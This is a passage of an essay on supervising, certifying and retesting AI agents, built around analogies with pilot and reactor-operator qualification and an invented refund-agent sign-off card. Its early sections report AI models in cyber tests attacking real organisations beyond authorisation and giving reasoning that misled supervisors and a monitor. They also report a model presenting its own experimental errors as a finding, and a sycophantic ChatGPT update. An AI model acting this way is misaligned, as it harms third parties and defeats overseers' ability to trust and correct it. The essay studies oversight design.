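But nobody supervised the runs, which lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, and Anthropic learned of the incidents only by reading old records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test. Anthropic found three incidents the next day and a fourth, from January, in August. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic acknowledged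 that monitoring the runs live would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

The UK AI Security Institute had similar trouble in a separate test of Mythos 5, for which it had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Someone who watched three randomly chosen runs would have had nearly an even chance of seeing none of the nine.

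These results are weak evidence about how often an agent would do such things in an office, because the exercises told the models to attack something and the testers had switched off safeguards that protect the public versions. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the safeguards on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it examined in depth. Anthropic was assessing its own product, though it has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, access to investigate.

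### Whether a supervisor could have judged the work

One of the models, which Anthropic uses only for research, stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic took some encouragement from this in July. A check pilot watching that run might have noted the model's good judgement.

When the researchers restarted the model from earlier points in the same run, it kept attacking on most of the new attempts, so the original stop may have been luck. Repeating the few most important decisions in this way would make a supervised trial much more informative.

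An agent's account of what it is doing can also mislead its supervisors. In July, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly described the real internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that the reasoning was biased. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was dealing with real systems, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly kept going, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their written reasoning.

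The same reasoning can mislead software that supervises other software. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reviews a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that no real harm was occurring. Monitors designed to block actions as they happen reliably caught these behaviours. Companies commonly use one AI system to monitor another, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

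Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the test as a simulation. This is sensible for supervised trials too, just as an examiner would not pass a pilot who ignored a fire warning in a simulator and then explained that the fire wasn't real.

In less dramatic work, the supervisor may not know enough to catch an error. During one of Epoch's research tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A supervisor who knew the field might have spotted the mistake, but another reader could easily have accepted the finding. A model reviewer would not necessarily solve this, since Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human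 work.

### Whether there was time to step in

A check pilot can take the controls within a second or two. The harmful software that Mythos 5 published was available for about an hour before the site's own security systems removed it. A daily review, like the doctor's in the second stage of Nolla's acne trial, would have come too late.

Since a supervisor cannot follow a fast agent step by step, the company can delay the actions that are hard to undo. If an agent prepares payments and the bank releases them the next morning, a supervisor has until then to cancel a bad one. The delay slows the work, but it lets a person intervene without watching every step.

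Clear limits also help. Anthropic's instructions for the security exercises did not specify which systems the models could attack. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, though it still sometimes did. Written limits therefore influence some agents, but serious risks still call for a technical barrier too.

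### A sign-off card for refunds

In this invented example, an online kitchen equipment shop wants an agent to issue refunds. The shop draws up a card listing what the agent would be allowed to do and what it must achieve first.

| Entry | Terms |
|---|---|
| Agent | One model version with a fixed set of instructions and tools |
| Task | Decide refund requests for orders that arrived late, damaged or with items missing |
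| Tools | Read order and delivery records, message the customer, request a payment |
| Permission level | Up to $50 alone; from $50 to $200 with a person's approval; anything larger goes to staff |
| Fixed limits | One refund per order, only to the card that paid; $2,000 a day across all copies of the agent |
| Cases for staff only | Injuries, legal threats, suspected fraud, a customer's third request in six months |
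| Examination | 400 new requests, each run five times, and 50 conversations with people who leave out details |
| Supervised cases | 600 real requests, with a person approving every payment: 300 late, 200 damaged, 100 with missing items |
| Pass mark | Errors in no more than 1 percent of supervised cases in each category |
| Examiner | A named manager from outside the refunds team and the team that built the agent |
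| Expiry | 1 June 2027, or as soon as the company changes the agent |

The payment service enforces the fixed limits. The daily limit covers all copies together because 50 copies with separate $2,000 limits could lose $100,000 in a day.

The card sets a minimum for each kind of request, much as the NRC requires trainee operators to perform particular control manipulations. Without those minimums, the agent might reach 600 cases by handling almost nothing but requests about late parcels, which it can check against a delivery record. Requests about damaged goods are harder because the agent has to interpret a photograph and a customer's description.

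During the supervised stage, reviewers write down their own decision before they see the agent's proposal, so they are less likely to just agree with it. They disagree with the agent in 27 of the 600 cases. The examiner looks at all 27 and decides that 12 are errors and 15 are matters of taste, such as whether a scratched pan deserves $10 or $15.

| Kind of request | Cases | Errors | Error rate |
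|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 300 | 2 | 0.7% |
| Damaged | 200 | 9 | 4.5% |
| Items missing | 100 | 1 | 1.0% |
| All | 600 | 12 | 2.0% |

The company has also tested the reviewers by planting 30 wrong proposals, of which they caught 24. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the agent has probably made about 15 errors, not just the 12 they caught. The examiner rereads some of the approved cases to look for the rest.

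The examiner signs the card only for refunds on late orders. The agent fails on damaged goods, so a person must still approve the refunds it proposes for them. It meets the pass mark on missing items, but one error in 100 cases is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 5 percent, by the same calculation as for Utah's trials, so the examiner asks for 200 more supervised cases. With a single sign-off for all refunds, the examiner would have had to either reject the agent for late orders, which it handles well, or approve it for damaged goods, which it handles badly.

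For late orders, the payment service holds each refund until ten the next morning. A member of staff checks the largest refunds and a random sample of the others, including some refusals, because a customer who wrongly gets nothing may not complain. If the sample contains more than two errors in a week, the agent automatically goes back to only proposing refunds until the examiner has looked into the cause.

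Some problems will not appear in the supervised cases. Once the agent is paying refunds by itself, customers may discover which wording gets a refund and share it online. The 600 supervised customers had not seen that advice, so staff cannot tell from their requests how the agent would handle a thousand people following it. The limits on repeat requests and daily payments would contain the loss while staff work out what has changed.

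## Hours, recency and requalification when the AI model changes

The refund agent's sign-off expires whenever the shop changes the agent, which the shop will want to do often. The rules on hours, recent practice and requalification that suit pilots and reactor operators therefore need adapting for AI agents.

### A thousand hours in one hour

A company can run 1,000 copies of an agent for an hour and record 1,000 hours of experience. Those hours are worth much less than a pilot's 1,000 hours, because every copy works on the same day, with the same prices and tools. For example, if the agent handles refunds and a courier's depot flooded that morning, most of the requests will be about late parcels.

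Statisticians allow for correlation between cases by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases in each batch and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a batch. If errors made in the same hour have a correlation of 0.05, then 1,000 requests handled in one hour provide about as much information about the error rate as 20 unrelated requests. Spread evenly over 50 separate hours, the same 1,000 requests provide as much information as about 513 unrelated requests.

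A supervised trial should therefore last a minimum number of days as well as cover a minimum number of cases. Delta argued similarly that 750 hours of airline flying take a pilot through every season. The shop might want its trial to include the returns that follow Christmas. But developers replace models so quickly that a version may be out of date before it has worked through one Christmas.

### Copies share their faults

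Driverless cars show that a system can drive many miles and still have a fault that every copy shares. Waymo's driving system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week, according to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. That autumn, NHTSA investigated a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus, then driven around it and past its extended stop arm, near students who were getting off. If a human driver had done this, other drivers would not have needed retraining. But Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software, the NTSB reports, because they all ran the same system.

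The recall covered software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. Waymo had reached 100 million miles before 20 August. At two million miles a week, the recalled software had driven at most about 22 million miles, and earlier versions had driven the rest of Waymo's total.

Shared software also lets a company repair every car at once, which no airline can do with its pilots. But a repair is another update and needs its own test. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the school bus repair had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Later that month Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over two other faults, entering closed freeway lanes and failing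 to stay stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

If one copy of an agent makes a serious mistake, the company should suspend all copies from that task until it knows the cause.

Using a different model to check the work helps less than it would if models made errors independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from picking wrong answers at random. For two closely related models, the figure was 97 percent. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

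*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar weakness in teams of agents that write and review code. Teamwork cut security flaws by up to half overall, but some kinds of flaw became more common with each round, partly because the reviewers grew overconfident. Several models shared many of these blind spots. A second model can still catch mistakes, but a company should not treat its approval as an independent opinion.

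### A fixed model does not forget

A model's parameters do not degrade with disuse, so a rule like three landings in 90 days would guard against a loss of skill that cannot happen. But the software that runs the model can change without the knowledge of the company using it.

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises Anthropic's published analysis, in which the company traced the problem to three separate infrastructure faults. The first fault began on 5 August and sent about 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. After a routine change at the end of the month, that share reached 16 percent in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

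Anthropic's tests did not reveal the faults, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. *Anthropic*, by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes the company as saying that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had dealt with all three causes by 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began. During that time, businesses using Claude could not detect the faults from the version number, because it had not changed.

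A business could protect itself by sending the same test requests through its working agent every day. With 50 requests a day, it would have had about a one in three chance of encountering the first fault when it affected 0.8 percent of requests, and would almost certainly have encountered it at 16 percent. Some of the affected answers would have looked normal, so a daily check would work best against large faults.

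In spring 2026, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, got worse after disuse, although its model had not changed. If a user left a session idle for more than an hour, a bug in the surrounding software deleted the agent's earlier reasoning at every later step. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the agent kept working but seemed forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find it.

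Disuse also leaves problems undiscovered. If an agent issues refunds every day, people will soon notice a broken connection to the order records. A similar fault in an agent that prepares annual accounts could go unnoticed for 11 months. Before that agent works again, the company should find out what has changed around it since it last ran, much as a returning reactor operator uses part of the required 40 hours to learn the plant's current condition.

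### An update that passed its tests

Requalification training helps a pilot recover skills they have already shown the airline. An updated AI model is more like a new variant of an aircraft, which behaves mostly as the previous one did but with some differences that may matter.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, reinforced their anger and doubts, and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's review process let the update through.

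The update had generally done well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

The user trial was the closest thing to supervised work, but users' approval could not expose the flattery because people tend to approve of answers that flatter them. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training the update, which probably made the problem worse. The kitchen shop would make the same mistake if it judged its refund agent by customer ratings, because a customer who wrongly receives $40 has no reason to complain.

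OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business AI systems, recommends testing a new model with the existing instructions before changing the instructions, so that a team can tell which change caused a fault. This is sensible, but the team also has to test the new model and new instructions together.

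### Better on average, worse on some cases

Even an update that improves a model overall can make some of its work worse. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive versions of several models the same instructions for grading how well passages answered search queries, and compared the grades with those of human assessors.

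When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, exact agreement with the human grades fell from 56 to 36 percent on one set of queries and from 60 to 39 percent on another. With different instructions, which split each judgement into smaller questions, the same update raised agreement from 39 to 45 percent on the first set and slightly on the second. So even if an update worked well with someone else's instructions, a company can't assume it is safe for its own agent.

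Yu and colleagues report that the newer model got wrong 28 percent of the judgements that the older model had got right. That figure is probably a share of all judgements, because the fall in agreement means that the newer model got more than a third of the older model's correct judgements wrong. Other updates caused fewer new errors. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with people more often than version 3.1 did, but it got some passages wrong that the older version had graded correctly, about 5.7 percent by the paper's count. The figure was 2.3 percent for the small step from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash.

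Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found the same pattern in small open models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points in the five main updates they studied. But on one set of programming tasks, each new version failed 17 to 40 tasks that its predecessor had solved.

Sheng and Lu also looked for a warning sign, such as low confidence, that would identify these new errors. No single sign worked best for every task and update, so a company cannot safely check only the new version's low-confidence answers. Both studies tested single answers, and agents doing long tasks may behave differently. Still, a company should expect an update to introduce some new errors even when average performance improves.

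### Credit between related aircraft

The FAA can give pilots credit on one aircraft for what they have done on a related one, but it still requires training on the differences. Under sections 121.400 and 121.418 of the eCFR, an airline chooses a "base aircraft" and asks the FAA to designate another aircraft of the same make as related to it. The credit can cover training, checks, recent landings, supervised flights and consolidation hours. The airline must also propose the subjects, manoeuvres and hours for the differences training.

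For variants of a single aircraft type, the rules on differences training require the full initial course, except for any subjects and manoeuvres the FAA finds unnecessary. The same default would suit AI agents. When the model changes, a company would repeat the whole qualification unless it had evidence that it could skip a part.

An aircraft manufacturer can list the parts it has changed, but nobody can list in advance all the ways a new AI model will behave differently. A company replacing a model has to find the differences by running both versions on the same requests. The old version keeps doing the work while the new one makes decisions that are not carried out, and staff read the cases where the two disagree.

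This comparison can put an upper limit on the new version's error rate. Every error the new version makes is on a case that the old version got either wrong or right. The new version's error rate therefore cannot exceed the old version's error rate plus the share of all cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

The refund agent made two errors in 300 late-order cases, or about 0.7 percent. Suppose the shop now runs a new version alongside the old one on 3,000 late orders, and the two give different answers on 60. Staff read those 60 and find six in which only the new version is wrong, which is 0.2 percent of the 3,000. Adding the old version's 0.7 percent, the new version's error rate should be no more than about 0.9 percent, which is within the shop's 1 percent pass mark. Staff have read 60 cases instead of 3,000.

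The result can be no more accurate than the original estimate, and two errors in 300 are compatible with a true error rate of about 2 percent. The method also suits single decisions better than conversations. If the new version asks a customer a different first question, the rest of the conversation will differ too, so staff can't compare the two versions line by line.

### The 737 MAX

Reducing requalification requirements because a new version resembles the old one is risky when the company requesting the reduction profits from making the differences look small. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the 737 MAX with little training, and the FAA accepted a computer-based course without simulator sessions. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aeroplane if the MAX required simulator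 training.

The MAX had a new automatic system, MCAS, that could push the nose down when a sensor showed the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to work at low speeds. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about this change. The FAA group they deceived, which was responsible for training requirements, left MCAS out of its report on the aircraft, and US airlines' manuals and training materials did not cover it.

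Faulty sensor readings then set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. More training alone might not have prevented the crashes, because MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing and the FAA had also told airlines how to respond to such a failure before the second crash. When the FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, it required both design changes and simulator training.

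AI developers also have a reason to present a new version as an easy replacement for the old one, and unlike Boeing, they may not know about the most important difference between the two. OpenAI did not proactively announce its GPT-4o update because it expected the update to be fairly subtle. A company that relies on an agent should therefore compare the versions itself or pay someone independent of the developer to do it.

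### Five changes to the refund agent

The shop needs tests it can rerun after each change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of important cases and past failures, and running it automatically whenever the model, the instructions or the main documents change. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) describes tests that look up the expected values in live records each time they run, so a new price does not make them obsolete.

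The table shows how much of its qualification the shop might repeat after five different changes.

| Change | Example | Evidence that still counts | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer releases a new version | Tests of the payment limits | The full examination on both versions, a side-by-side run on real requests, then 200 refunds with a person approving each |
| Instructions | A new line limits replies to 50 words | Tests of the payment limits | The full examination with and without the new line, then a week of closer sampling |
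| Tool | The order system starts recording split deliveries | Results on requests that do not use delivery records | Every test that uses those records, including missing data and time-outs |
| Permission | The agent may pay up to $100 alone, instead of $50 | Staff decisions on its past proposals between $50 and $100 | The error rate on those proposals, and attempts to break the new limit |
| User group | The shop starts selling to restaurants | Tests of tools and payment limits | New conversations with people acting as restaurant buyers, then supervised cases from real ones |

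A full examination can be worthwhile even for one new line of instructions, as a change to Claude Code shows. On 16 April 2026, after several weeks of testing had found no problem, Anthropic told the agent to write no more than 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in a final reply. A broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop for two models, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. It now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions.

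Raising the agent's refund limit is like promoting a first officer to captain on the same aeroplane. The shop already has a useful record, because the agent has been proposing refunds of $50 to $100 for staff to approve. Staff should still watch for customers who raise their claims to just under the new limit.

The shop could most easily overlook the change of users, because the agent stays the same and its sign-off would not expire. OpenAI says people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. The shop should list the intended customers on the sign-off card and check from time to time who is writing to the agent.

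Software can screen some updates before anyone tests them by hand. In an experiment in *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), automatic checks blocked 18 of 24 faulty upgrades and accepted all 18 sound ones. The faults included unexpected new permissions and worse behaviour. Such checks are a good first filter, but they missed a quarter of the faulty upgrades.

### Whether companies can afford to retest

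The strongest practical objection is that models change too often to repeat the qualification each time. Google released four versions of Gemini Flash between May and September 2026. If the shop repeated its original qualification after every release, it would need 2,000 test runs, 50 conversations and 600 supervised cases about once a month. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives an example with 50 scenarios run 100 times each, or 5,000 runs for every check. A company facing this much testing may keep an old model with known faults, or quietly skip the tests.

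Automated testing is the easier cost to reduce. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, estimated how well a programming agent would do on 500 tasks by running it on 100 of them. This cut the cost from $225 to $47, and the estimated success rate was off by 0.8 percentage points. *AgentAssay* reports savings of 5 to 20 times, partly from analysing recordings of earlier runs. However, recordings of an old model cannot show what a new one would do.

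An error of 0.8 points is small for a programming benchmark but nearly as large as the shop's 1 percent allowance. A short test is more useful for rejecting a bad update early. When Asgari and colleagues had another AI model pick the tasks that looked hardest, 53 percent of them exposed failures, compared with 27 percent of randomly selected tasks. The shop could try each release on a few hard requests and save the full examination for a version it intends to use.

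People's time is harder to save. At three minutes each, 600 supervised cases take 30 hours. Reading the 60 disagreements from the side-by-side run would take three hours, and approving the 200 refunds afterwards would take another ten.

The shop can also update less often, perhaps staying with one version for six months and testing only the release it wants next, as long as the developer still offers the old one. It would get improvements later, and a security problem could force an early change. The payment limits are set outside the agent and apply whichever model it uses, so a retest does not have to rule out a $50,000 mistake.

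Some updates will still cost more to check than they are worth. The shop can then keep its current version, or go back to having a person approve each refund.
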